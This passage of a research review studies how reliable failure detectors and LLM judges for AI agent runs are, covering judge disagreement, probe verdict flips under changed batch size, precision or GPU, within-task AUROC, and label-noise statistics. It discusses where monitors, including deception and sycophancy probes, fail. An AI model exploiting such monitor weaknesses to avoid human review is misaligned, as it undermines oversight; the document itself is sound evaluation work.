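The two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 trajectories. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21, and GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 all agreed on just 3. Some of this disagreement comes from variation within each judge, since o3 usually failed to repeat its own answer. A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent and still reported mistakes in most of the successful runs.

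Of the 162 steps that the four judges labelled in failed runs, 107 showed no drop in the estimated chance of success. That count overstates how many labels were wrong, because 43 labels came after the point of no return, when the chance of success was already close to zero, and 16 continuations on each side of a step can easily miss a small drop. Still, the judges rarely found large drops, and only 9 labels had an estimated drop of at least 20 percentage points.

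The paper's more striking result is that the judges named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. This is weaker evidence against them, because the researchers' own procedure often can't locate that step exactly.

Human labels are inconclusive. A person with a software-engineering background and Claude Opus 5.5 separately labelled 30 of the failures from the same pages and agreed on 15. Together they raised only one false alarm in the ten successful runs, far fewer than the GPT-6 judges. But success did not drop at 5 of the 10 human-labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested.

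### Variation in outcome judges

A software test usually gives the same patch the same grade each time. Other benchmarks use a language model to decide whether a run succeeded, which adds another reason labels can change. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 258 tasks that require agents to use tools and images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges each run on five criteria, such as whether the agent avoided unintended actions, and a run passes only if it meets all five.

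For two agents, they repeated the whole run three times. Separately, they kept the trajectories fixed and repeated only the judging three times. These are the standard deviations of the success rate, in percentage points:

| Agent's model | Whole run repeated | Only the judging repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Repeating the whole run includes judging it again, so the first column should be larger. For Kimi it is smaller, which shows that three repetitions are too few to separate the agent's contribution from the judge's. But the judge's contribution is clearly not negligible. With 258 independent tasks, standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.95 points imply that the judge's verdict changes on about 3% to 5% of identical trajectories.

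Consistent errors by the judge are a bigger problem for failure labels, and running the judge again would not reveal them. Three people labelled 100 of the trajectories. The judge labelled 66 of these as failures, but in 12 of the 66, at least two of the three people thought the agent had succeeded.

Changing the judge also affected the scores much more than rerunning the agent did. Claude 4.5 Opus had a success rate of 48.8% with the usual judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash, and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B. The agents ranked nearly the same with all three judges, but individual labels from different judges would not be interchangeable.

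### Three ways to label one failed run

In one of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the agent was working on an issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It solved the same task in six of the other seven runs. None of the four judges found a mistake in the failed trajectory, but the success rate of its continuations fell by about 65 percentage points at step 19, before the agent's first edit at step 22 and the first visible sign of failure at step 27.

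There are at least three reasonable ways to label this example:

| Labelling rule | Label | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome | Failure | Did this run fail? |
| Majority of reruns | Success | Does the agent usually solve this task? |
| Estimated failure probability | 25%, from 2 failures in 8 runs | How often does the agent fail this task? |

The recorded outcome is the right label for testing whether a detector can recognise this failed trajectory. The majority rule would count a correct flag on the bad patch as a false alarm. Of the 380 failed runs in the pool, 38 belong to tasks that the agent solved at least five times out of eight, and another 16 to tasks with a tied result.

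The majority label is more useful for choosing tasks that an agent can normally handle. But it treats a task the agent completed in five of eight runs the same as one it completed in all eight, although the agent is far more likely to fail the first task on the next run.

An estimated failure probability keeps that difference, and researchers can calculate this probability for a prefix as well as for the whole task. It is therefore the best target for a detector meant to warn people while the agent is still working. In the scikit-learn run, the initial estimate of the chance of failure was 25%, but the estimate after step 19 was over 85%. A detector trained with the final label on every step would learn to treat the promising early steps as failures too.

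The estimate can be rough. Two failures in eight runs give an estimate of 25%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 59%. When Shen and colleagues restarted the scikit-learn task from the beginning, all the continuations succeeded, so 25% was probably too high.

On a Django task in the same study, by contrast, the agent succeeded in two of the first eight runs but failed all 24 new runs in a later check. If its true success rate had been 25%, the probability of 24 straight failures would have been only 0.1%. The study had included the task because the agent solved it at least twice in the early runs, a criterion that favoured tasks on which the agent had been lucky. Researchers who use reruns to select tasks should estimate failure probabilities from a separate set of runs.

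## Experiments on detectors under changed serving configurations

A new serving configuration can change the activations that a probe reads, the text the model generates, and whether the run succeeds. Khatri measured how changed activations and changed text affect probes that classify short texts. No one has yet measured how changed outcomes affect a detector of agent failures, but studies of repeated agent runs show how a detector can score well without recognising which runs fail.

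### 768 probes on three models

Khatri used positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and spam and non-spam text messages. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B each processed the texts at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in FP32, FP16 and BF16, and continued every text for 20 tokens under greedy decoding. Khatri saved the activations at four depths in each model and at four token positions: the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

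The probes were logistic regressions and small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one precision at batch size 4, then tested it on the other batch sizes and precisions. Excluding Gemma's FP16 runs, which overflowed, this gave 768 probes and 5,568 accuracy comparisons. Retraining all the probes on the same saved activations reproduced every accuracy exactly, so the differences came from the language models' runs, not from training the probes.

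The text is identical in both runs up to the last prompt token, so a changed verdict there can only come from changed activations. At the generated tokens, the text may also differ. To separate the two effects, Khatri used the saved logits to determine which token each run produced at each of the four positions. A text counts as matched if two runs produced the same token at all four positions, and as diverged otherwise.

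The table covers 174 pairs of runs. The middle columns give verdict flips, the percentage of texts on which the same probe gave different verdicts in the two runs. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Token the probe reads | Flips, all texts | Flips, matched | Flips, diverged | Accuracy change | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.076 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
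| Generated token 5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 | 0.18 | +0.02 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 7.48 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 | 0.31 | +0.05 |

Changed activations alone almost never flip a detector's verdict. About a fifth of the texts diverged, and those texts account for 96% of the flips at token 20.

The flip rate for diverged texts rises from 3.75% to 12.87%. Most of this rise comes from how the table groups texts, rather than from longer stretches of changed text affecting the probe more. A text whose two versions first differ at token 20 counts as diverged in every row, including the row for token 5, where the versions still matched. Only a third of the diverging texts had split by token 5. If the others flipped as rarely as matched texts, those that had already split flipped about 11% of the time, close to the rate at token 20.

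Precision mainly determines how often the text changes. When only the batch size changed, 3.6% of verdicts at token 20 flipped in BF16, 0.63% in FP16 and none in FP32. Among texts that diverged, between 12.5% and 15.8% of verdicts flipped, whichever setting had changed.

In FP32, changing only the batch size flipped no verdicts in 201,960 evaluations across the four positions. Some of these verdicts had almost no chance of flipping, because nearly all of Llama's and Qwen's activations at the prompt were bit-for-bit identical. Activations at the generated tokens did differ, typically by less than one part in a million, but no verdicts flipped there either.

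The language model's next tokens were much less stable than the probes' classifications. At the last prompt token, changing the batch size in BF16 flipped 0.14% of the classifications but changed 2.1% of the next tokens, 15 times the rate. The top two of some 100,000 candidate tokens often have nearly equal scores, whereas a probe that separates two distinct classes seldom produces a score close to its threshold.

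Detectors that compare a new example with its nearest neighbours in a stored collection could be more fragile. In BF16, the sets of ten nearest neighbours found at different batch sizes overlapped by about 95% at the prompt, but only 40% to 49% at token 20. Khatri did not test such a detector.

### How accuracy hides changed verdicts

When there are only two classes, a flipped verdict turns either a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose that a probe classifies 1,000 texts in two runs, with about the flip rate that Khatri found at token 20:

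| | Right in run B | Wrong in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in run A | 865 | 15 |
| Wrong in run A | 13 | 107 |

The probe's accuracy is 88.0% in run A and 87.8% in run B, yet 28 verdicts differ between the runs. Of these, 15 change from correct to incorrect and 13 from incorrect to correct, so their effects on accuracy nearly cancel.

The two numbers tend to be similar because flips happen near the probe's decision boundary, where the probe is right about half the time, and because rounding noise is about equally likely to push the probe's score either way. In Khatri's data at token 20, 6,671 verdicts flipped from the first class to the second and 6,813 flipped the other way.

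These flips matter little to a researcher who only wants to know how accurate a probe is, but they matter more if the probe decides which agent runs a person will review. A configuration change that nobody meant to be significant would then reverse the review decision for 28 of every 1,000 runs.

Khatri reports that AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points, but this figure appears to be the largest of four signed averages, each over 174 pairs of runs, so increases and decreases cancel. AUROC may have moved further in individual pairs, as accuracy at generated tokens did. Changes in that accuracy averaged only −0.02 points, although single comparisons moved by up to 2.35 points. The probes' scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.96 at token 20, so the ranking stayed mostly the same.

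### From spam to agent failures

Khatri's tasks are fairly easy. At the prompt, the probes correctly classified 85% to 87% of reviews and 98% to 99% of text messages in the spam task. At the generated tokens, accuracy changed nearly twice as much on the reviews as on the easier spam task. Probes for deception or misuse often must separate less distinct examples while raising very few false alarms, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive to serving changes.

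The batches were also small compared with those on a busy server, and all three models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The texts were only 20 tokens long. Long agent runs in BF16 almost always diverge, so if these flip rates applied to agents, the 12.9% flip rate for diverged texts would be a better estimate than the overall 2.8%.

The study can't isolate the effect of the GPU. Most runs used an NVIDIA L4, but the two 8-billion-parameter models did not fit on it in FP32, so Khatri ran them on an A100. Every comparison between GPU types is therefore also a comparison between number formats. Accuracy changed about as much within one GPU type as between the two, but the two sets of comparisons contain different mixtures of number formats, so subtracting one change from the other would not give the GPU's contribution.

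The labels are another important difference from failure detection. A film review remains positive whatever the model writes after it, so its dataset label stays correct when the generated text changes. In an agent's run, the new text may lead to a different outcome, so a flipped verdict may be correct. Khatri's experiment doesn't show how often that happens, or how well a probe would work if some of its training labels were wrong.

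### Judges that write their verdicts

Some detectors are language model judges, which read a text and write a verdict. Because they generate the verdict as text, they lack the protection that a wide margin gives a probe. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four such judges on a commercial cloud platform. Each judge compared the same chatbot answers ten times at temperature 0, with the model version fixed.

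On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, the verdict flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ma and colleagues judged agent trajectories repeatedly, and their results imply a flip rate close to Gemini's.

Most of Gemini's flips did not show up in the ranking of the ten chatbots. The top group, whatever its size, contained the same chatbots in all ten runs. The Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Aggregation therefore hides flips only when they are few compared with the gaps between the candidates.

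Ayyagari did not establish why the verdicts changed, but suspects batching and differences in hardware.

### Recognising hard tasks instead of failing runs

A failure detector can get a high AUROC without detecting anything that goes wrong in a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two Django tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. The paper's example predictor uses no information from the runs and gives every attempt at the easier task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one 0.9.

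Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the tasks are reversed, so the ranking is wrong. The remaining 18 pairs each contain two attempts at the same task, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the predictor can't tell a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task.

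Within-task AUROC removes this advantage by comparing failures only with successes by the same model on the same task. If task u has S_u successes, F_u failures and an AUROC of A_u, then

A_within = Σ S_u F_u A_u / Σ S_u F_u

Tasks that the agent always or never solves drop out, because they have no pairs to compare. Any predictor that gives all attempts at a task the same score gets exactly 0.5.

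The ordinary, pooled AUROC combines both kinds of comparison:

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs from the same model and task, and A_cross is the AUROC on all other pairs. In the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was at most 0.07%. If a detector's within-task AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1 while its ranking of the other pairs stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003.

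The table compares the two measures for several predictors. "Automata" and "EarlyEval" are published failure detectors, which the researchers rebuilt or ran again.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, run not seen | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Agent's behaviour, first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Agent's behaviour, first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Automata, after one turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
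| EarlyEval, before the agent acts | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

The first four rows come from about 80,000 coding runs by Llama-3 models, and the last from 67,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. The stronger Qwen model's failures were harder to predict. Even after 20 turns, predictors based on its behaviour had a within-task AUROC of about 0.5.

The pattern also appeared among 17 models in another collection. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This may be because weaker models make more visible mistakes, but the models also differ in other ways.

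#### What the probes could tell apart

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested whether activations contain information about failure that the agent's visible behaviour lacks. Two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. The researchers trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the agent's message after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, at four depths in the model, and tested them on tasks not in the training data.

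The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. One Qwen probe reached 0.551, which remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers added a feature that encoded the outcome, a probe scored 1.000, which showed that the method worked. The Laguna experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUROC of about 0.554, so a small early signal could still exist.

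The activations contained plenty of information about the task, since probes could identify the software project almost perfectly and predict the length of the trajectory. A simple baseline using the number of tokens and turns so far beat Laguna's best probe in pooled AUROC, but it scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within a task.

Even a good probe can have a low within-task score early in a run, because no detector can reliably predict an outcome that is still undecided. In the Django example from Bjarnason and colleagues, the failed and successful runs shared their first 93 tokens. A detector that read only those tokens could have told the runs apart only by rounding noise. The continuations by Shen and colleagues also showed that many runs lose their chance of success gradually.

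Knowing a task's difficulty is still useful. In simulations that replayed recorded runs with a budget of 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and cost solved 162 tasks, while taking tasks in turn solved 53. Stopping unpromising runs requires distinguishing runs that will fail from runs that will succeed on the same task. For Laguna, adding a monitor after five turns began to help only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

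A stable pooled AUROC for a detector on a second GPU would be poor evidence that the failure labels had stayed the same. Suppose that the agent in the two-task example again solves nine attempts at one task and one at the other, but that different attempts fail. Some labels have changed, yet the predictor that knows only the tasks still scores 0.90.

### Do the early-abort probes detect failing runs?

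Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report much better early predictions in *Doomed from the Start*. They trained linear probes to predict failure from the activations at the end of an agent's action in each round. Their agents used three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and worked in two environments. In TextCraft, the agent crafts an item by following recipes, and in WebShop, it looks for a product that fits a request.

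In TextCraft, the AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third.

These figures don't show whether a probe detects a failing run or a hard task. Ruan and colleagues kept all attempts at a task on the same side of each split, so a probe could not score well just by memorising which training tasks the agent had failed. But it could still learn general signs of a hard task, such as a long recipe, and use them on new tasks. The AUROC compares failed attempts with successful ones, mostly from different tasks. In the first round, at most 1% of these pairs come from the same task in TextCraft (100 tasks, eight attempts each) and at most 0.5% in WebShop (200 tasks, four attempts each).

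Ruan and colleagues also found that activations predicted failure earlier than behaviour did. Their behavioural measures were the probability of the agent's chosen tokens, the lengths of its input and output, and the number of earlier error messages. In the first round, these measures contain little information about the task, while activations can encode the whole task description. A classifier given only that description would be a better comparison for that round.

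There are reasons to think the probes detect more than difficulty. The task description is available from the start, so the improvement in WebShop must come from later events. The agent may have made a recognisable mistake, or the search results may have revealed that the product was hard to find, which could be true in every attempt. The set of unfinished runs also changes from round to round. The agents were small, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that weaker agents' failures are easier to predict within a task.

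Ruan and colleagues already have several attempts at each task, so they could calculate AUROC within tasks from the existing scores, without running the agents again. This would show how much of the signal reflects differences between runs of the same task.

The researchers placed a stopping rule at each of the first six rounds and tuned the rules together to keep about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. In the best cases, this saved 60.2% of generated tokens in TextCraft and 54.9% in WebShop. These savings are impressive even if the probes mostly detect task difficulty. But in that case, an operator could save more by not starting the hardest tasks, and the would-be successful runs that the system stops would tend to be rare successes on hard tasks.

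Both probe studies obtained their activations by replaying recorded tokens through the model instead of generating the text again, so each outcome label still matches its text. The replayed activations may differ slightly from the original ones, but Khatri's results suggest that this seldom changes a verdict when the text is the same.

### Detectors tested on more than one GPU type

Ruan and colleagues ran their experiments on one server with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, and testing on a single type of GPU seems to be normal. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy on one RTX 5090. They expect AUROCs on other hardware to fall within their confidence intervals, but they report no scores from a second GPU. The interval for one of the deception probes, based on 54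 examples, runs from 0.70 to 0.93, so its AUROC could change a lot and still fall within it.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both the A100 and the H200. Its detectors check whether a company that serves an open-weight model is running it as advertised and hasn't, for example, secretly switched to a lower-precision number format. They don't look for failed tasks.

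In one version, the company sends compressed activations, and a verifier compares them with its own. The researchers used this to detect whether Qwen3-30B-A3B's attention values were being stored in 8 bits. When both sides used an H200, reaching an AUROC of 0.999 (calculated at false-positive rates below 1%) required 0.28 bytes of activation data per token. When the company used an A100 and the verifier an H200, it required 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much.

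Another version compares only the generated tokens, using the same random seed on both sides. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, it worked almost as well with a mixture of GPU types as with matching hardware. Hardware differences matter most when a detector looks for changes about as small as the rounding noise. Signs that an agent is failing are presumably larger, so these results don't predict how much worse a failure detector would perform.

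Karvonen and colleagues also found that one of their measures, the average improbability of the generated tokens, differed slightly but consistently between GPU types. Classifiers used this difference and achieved somewhat elevated detection rates even for configurations that should have been indistinguishable. A failure detector could similarly learn to recognise the GPU type if most of the failed runs in its training set came from one type.

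No study appears to have reported a failure detector's score on agent runs from two GPU types. Such a study could first replay trajectories from one GPU on the other, which changes the activations but not the text or labels. It could then run the agent on the same tasks several times on each GPU and compare verdict flips and within-task AUROC with those from reruns on a single GPU. The replay would measure the effect of hardware on the probe's input, and the new runs would also capture its effect on the text and outcome.

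## Statistical analysis of label errors in detector scores

A wrong label can change a detector's reported performance even if the detector stays the same. For AUROC, a short calculation gives the size of the change if the label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores.

Treat failures as the positive class. Let α be the share of labelled failures that actually succeeded, and β the share of labelled successes that actually failed. These errors arise when a label comes from a different run than the one the detector reads, or from a judge that makes mistakes. AUROC compares a random labelled failure with a random labelled success, and with imperfect labels there are four kinds of pair. A is the true AUROC:

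| Labelled failure is actually a | Labelled success is actually a | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled failure scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure | success | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| failure | failure | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| success | success | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| success | failure | αβ | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

observed AUROC = ½ + (1 − α − β)(A − ½)

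*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves that label errors multiply the detector's lead over guessing (its score minus ½) by 1 − α − β. If α and β add up to 1, the runs labelled as failures and the runs labelled as successes contain the same mix of true failures and true successes, so every detector scores ½.

The factor is the same for all detectors, so with enough data their ranking does not change. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) calls the AUROC "unbiased" in this case, but that is true only of the ranking, because the paper's appendix shows that the AUROC itself moves towards ½.

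Two other papers give a simpler version for data with equal numbers of failures and successes, where a flip rate of p makes both α and β equal to p. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) write the observed value as A(1 − 2p) + p. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) derive the same loss and note that the best detectors' scores fall the most. With 10% of labels flipped, a perfect detector scores 0.90, while one that guesses still scores 0.50.

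### Rare failures

The balanced version is far too optimistic when failures are rare. Take 1,000 trajectories with 50 true failures, and flip 2% of all labels. One of the 50 failures becomes a labelled success, and 19 of the 950 successes become labelled failures. There are now 68 labelled failures, of which 19 are false, so α is 19/68, or 0.28. Among the 932 labelled successes there is one true failure, so β is only 0.001. A true AUROC of 0.95 comes out as

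½ + 0.72 × 0.45 = 0.82

The balanced formula would have predicted 0.93. The table shows how the same detector and the same 2% flip rate play out at other failure rates:

| True failure rate | Labelled failures that are false | Observed AUROC (true value 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 8% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 28% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 67% | 0.65 |

An ordinary confidence interval does not account for the bias from flipped labels. In the 5% case, a standard approximation that treats the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.89, which excludes the true value. Adding more trajectories with the same flip rate would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

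The flips lower recall much more than precision. Recall is the share of failures that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that are failures. Suppose the detector flags 40 of the 50 failures and 60 of the 950 successes, which gives a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%. After the flips, about 40 of the 100 flagged runs still have a failure label, so precision barely changes. But the number of labelled failures rises from 50 to 68, so recall drops to 59%.

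Precision can't change by more than the flip rate, because each flagged run has only a 2% chance of a wrong label. Recall is averaged over all runs labelled as failures, and the detector rarely flags those labelled wrongly. With perfect labels, recall does not depend on how rare failures are, but Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that it does when the reference labels contain errors. For the detector above, apparent recall would be 79% at a failure rate of 50% but only 31% at a rate of 1%.

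Because failures are rare, the label errors also take little work to fix if someone can establish the right label by inspection. The 19 false failures cause nearly all of the drop in observed AUROC. Checking the 68 labelled failures by hand and correcting the wrong labels would bring it back to 0.95, even though one hidden failure would remain among the 932 labelled successes.

### Errors concentrated in uncertain tasks

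The formula assumes that a mislabelled success gets the same kind of score as any other success. This assumption fails when labels flip between reruns, because flips are most common on tasks that the agent solves about half the time, and a detector whose scores track task difficulty gives those tasks middling scores.

Suppose a researcher reruns 100 tasks on a second GPU and tests a detector on the new trajectories, but keeps the old labels. The agent always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves another 40, and solves the remaining 20 half the time. About ten of those 20 will have a label that doesn't match the new run, five in each direction, so α and β are both about 0.1.

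One detector separates the new failures from the new successes perfectly, but gives the 20 uncertain tasks scores between those of the easy and hard tasks. A second detector scores tasks only by difficulty, and gives all 20 the same score.

| Detector | AUROC with correct labels | Formula's prediction for old labels | Actual AUROC with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
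| Knows only task difficulty | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The formula predicts too large a drop because it assumes that a mislabelled success outscores only half of the other successes. Here, a mislabelled success outscores all the runs of the 40 easy tasks. Using the formula to correct the AUROC of 0.98 would give 1.10, which is above the maximum of 1.

The drop of 0.02 looks harmless, but it is the perfect detector's entire advantage. For a task with success rate p, the old label says nothing about how the new run ended, so α is p and β is 1 − p. They always add up to 1, and the within-task AUROC is ½ for any detector, however good. A researcher who regenerates the text and keeps the old labels can't test whether a detector recognises failing runs. (If the two runs share a long prefix before they diverge, their outcomes are related and some of the signal survives.)

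The 150 coding tasks from Shen and colleagues show the same gap with real success rates. Another run of the same task succeeded after 17% of failures and failed after 8% of successes, which makes the factor 0.75. Ranking the tasks by their observed success rates gives an AUROC of 0.98. The formula gives 0.86 for labels from another set of runs, but the AUROC would hardly change, because the ranking depends only on the task and the new labels come from the same success rates.

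### Errors shared by the label and the detector

Correlated errors can also make a detector look much better or worse than it is. In the rare-failure example, the formula assumes that each of the 19 false failures outscores half of the correctly labelled successes. With the same number of wrong labels, the observed AUROC is about 0.94 if they outscore 90% of those successes and about 0.74 if they outscore only 20%.

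When label errors correlate with detector scores, the usual cause is a feature that affects both. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length was such a feature in tests of 8 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty. The tests covered 4 question-answering datasets and 4 models, and used 7 ways to mark an answer correct. Some of these marking methods compare the wording with a reference answer and tend to mark long answers as wrong. Under several of them, using answer length alone as the uncertainty score was competitive with real methods. When a language model judged the answers, length ranked last. The judge also agreed better with people, who labelled 450 answers.

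A version of this problem is well studied in medical testing. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test finds only half of the true cases and gives no false positives, while a new test finds 80% of them. Measured against the reference test, the new test appears to find the correct 80% if the two tests miss cases independently, but 96% if their results on sick patients have a correlation of 0.4.

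A comparison between two detectors can be biased when only one of them shares the labeller's mistakes. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which the estimated difference in accuracy between two tests was strongly biased only in this situation. The same could happen if a language model labels agent runs and researchers then compare a detector built on a similar model with one that counts error messages. The first detector would be scored as correct when it repeated the labeller's mistakes.

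*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that labels on agent runs can be systematically wrong. The study gave eight models mathematics problems and a calculator that sometimes returned corrupted results, with up to 1,000 runs per model. The models often replaced a corrupted value without calling the calculator again. This stopped the error, but the automatic label for verification recorded that no check had taken place. Such labelling errors depend on how the agent works, which is also what a behavioural detector measures.

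The labelling method can change which detector ranks best. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared two ways of marking answers. When they chose the most favourable marking method for each uncertainty method, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is under the model, ranked in the top three in 44% of cases. When they averaged over several judges, it did so in 12.5%. None of these studies measures how strongly a failure detector's scores correlate with hardware-related label changes, so the size of the simple formula's error for real agents is still unknown.

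### Outcomes that are still undecided

A detector can also lose points when every label is right, because the outcome may still be open when it reads the prefix.

Suppose half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and a detector has to predict failures before the runs show any sign of how they will end. The best it can do is rank the runs by their probability of failure. The pairs then divide as they did for the two Django tasks discussed earlier, so the AUROC is again 0.90. Here 0.90 is the maximum, even for a detector that knows the exact success rates.

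For any mixture of prefixes, the ceiling is

½ + (average of |q − q′|) / (4π(1 − π))

where q and q′ are the failure probabilities of two prefixes drawn at random and π is the overall failure rate. The more the probabilities differ from one prefix to another, the higher the ceiling. If half the tasks succeeded 75% of the time and half 25%, it would be only 0.75.

A reported score of 0.90 is therefore ambiguous. It could come from a perfect detector with 10% of its labels flipped, or from a detector with no label errors that has reached the ceiling set by nondeterminism. Better labelling would raise the first score to 1.00 but would not change the second. Applying the correction formula to the second score would credit the detector with predictions that no detector could make.

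Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated the AUROC ceiling before a run starts on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as retail and telecom support. Across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent settings, ranking tasks by their observed failure rates gave a median AUROC of 0.954. This is too high because each failure rate includes the outcome of the run being scored. Leaving that run out gave a median of 0.855, which is probably too low because there were only about four attempts per task, and the remaining three give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. The real ceiling should lie between the two. It rises as runs proceed and their outcomes become settled.

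### Wrong labels in training

Errors in the test labels distort a detector's score even after the detector is trained, while those in the training labels change the detector itself, though they often do less harm than one might expect.

If the errors are independent of the input within each true class, the formula implies that the detector with the highest AUROC on the labels with errors also has the highest AUROC on the correct labels. Menon and colleagues (2015) point out that a developer can use this result without knowing α or β. They find that, among common measures, essentially only the balanced error, which averages the error rates on the two classes, shares this property.

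Label errors can still make the trained detector worse when data are limited. Their bound on how far its AUROC falls short of the best possible grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α − β), which is about 1.4 for the rare-failure example and 3 when only 1% of runs fail. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that training on noisy labels has the right objective, but that the noise can still affect what a model learns from a finite sample.

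Training can also work when label errors are concentrated among ambiguous cases. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the correct ranking stays optimal under conditions that include this pattern. They also trained classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens, flipping labels more often for digits near the boundary. A linear classifier's accuracy on correctly labelled test digits was 98.7% when 16% of the training labels were wrong and 69% when 45% were wrong.

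Their guarantee requires that, for every example, the chance of flipping a true failure and the chance of flipping a true success add up to less than 1. Old labels on regenerated runs don't meet this condition, because the two chances for each task are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. A probe trained on these labels can learn which tasks are hard, but the labels contain no information about which runs of a task fail.

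If there is only enough money to check some of the labels, the test labels should be checked first. A detector trained on poor labels but tested on good ones is still scored fairly, even if its score is low. If the test labels are poor, nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the detector or the labels.

Researchers can also measure the effect of label errors by adding more of them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues corrupted known fractions of the success labels, retrained their predictor and recorded how far the score fell. They concluded that the mislabelling rate in their data was too small to hide a within-task AUROC of around 0.60 or higher, though smaller effects could still exist.

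### Keeping reruns of a task together

All runs of a task should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, a detector can learn to recognise the task and predict its most common outcome in the training data.

In the example with success rates of 90% and 10%, a detector that memorised each task's usual outcome would score about 0.90 on held-out runs of the same tasks but 0.50 on new tasks. A probe can easily memorise outcomes because activations can reveal which software project the agent is working on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore kept all runs of a task in the same split, both when tuning their probes' settings and in the final test. For a detector meant to work on unfamiliar software, keeping all runs from a project in the same split would be safer still.

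### Confidence intervals that include label uncertainty

Runs of the same task are not independent. If the 50 failures in the rare-failure example came from five tasks that the agent failed ten times each, they would provide little more information about failures than five independent failures would. An interval calculated as if all 50 were independent would be much too narrow.

A bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, can take this into account:

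1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set. Each drawn task brings all its runs.
2. Within each drawn task, draw the same number of runs with replacement.
3. Redraw any uncertain labels. If a judge graded a run several times, pick one of its verdicts at random. If the label of a prefix comes from a few continuations, draw a failure probability from the range they allow, and then draw a label with that probability.
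4. Recompute the AUROC from the detector's existing scores. Repeat all the steps a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

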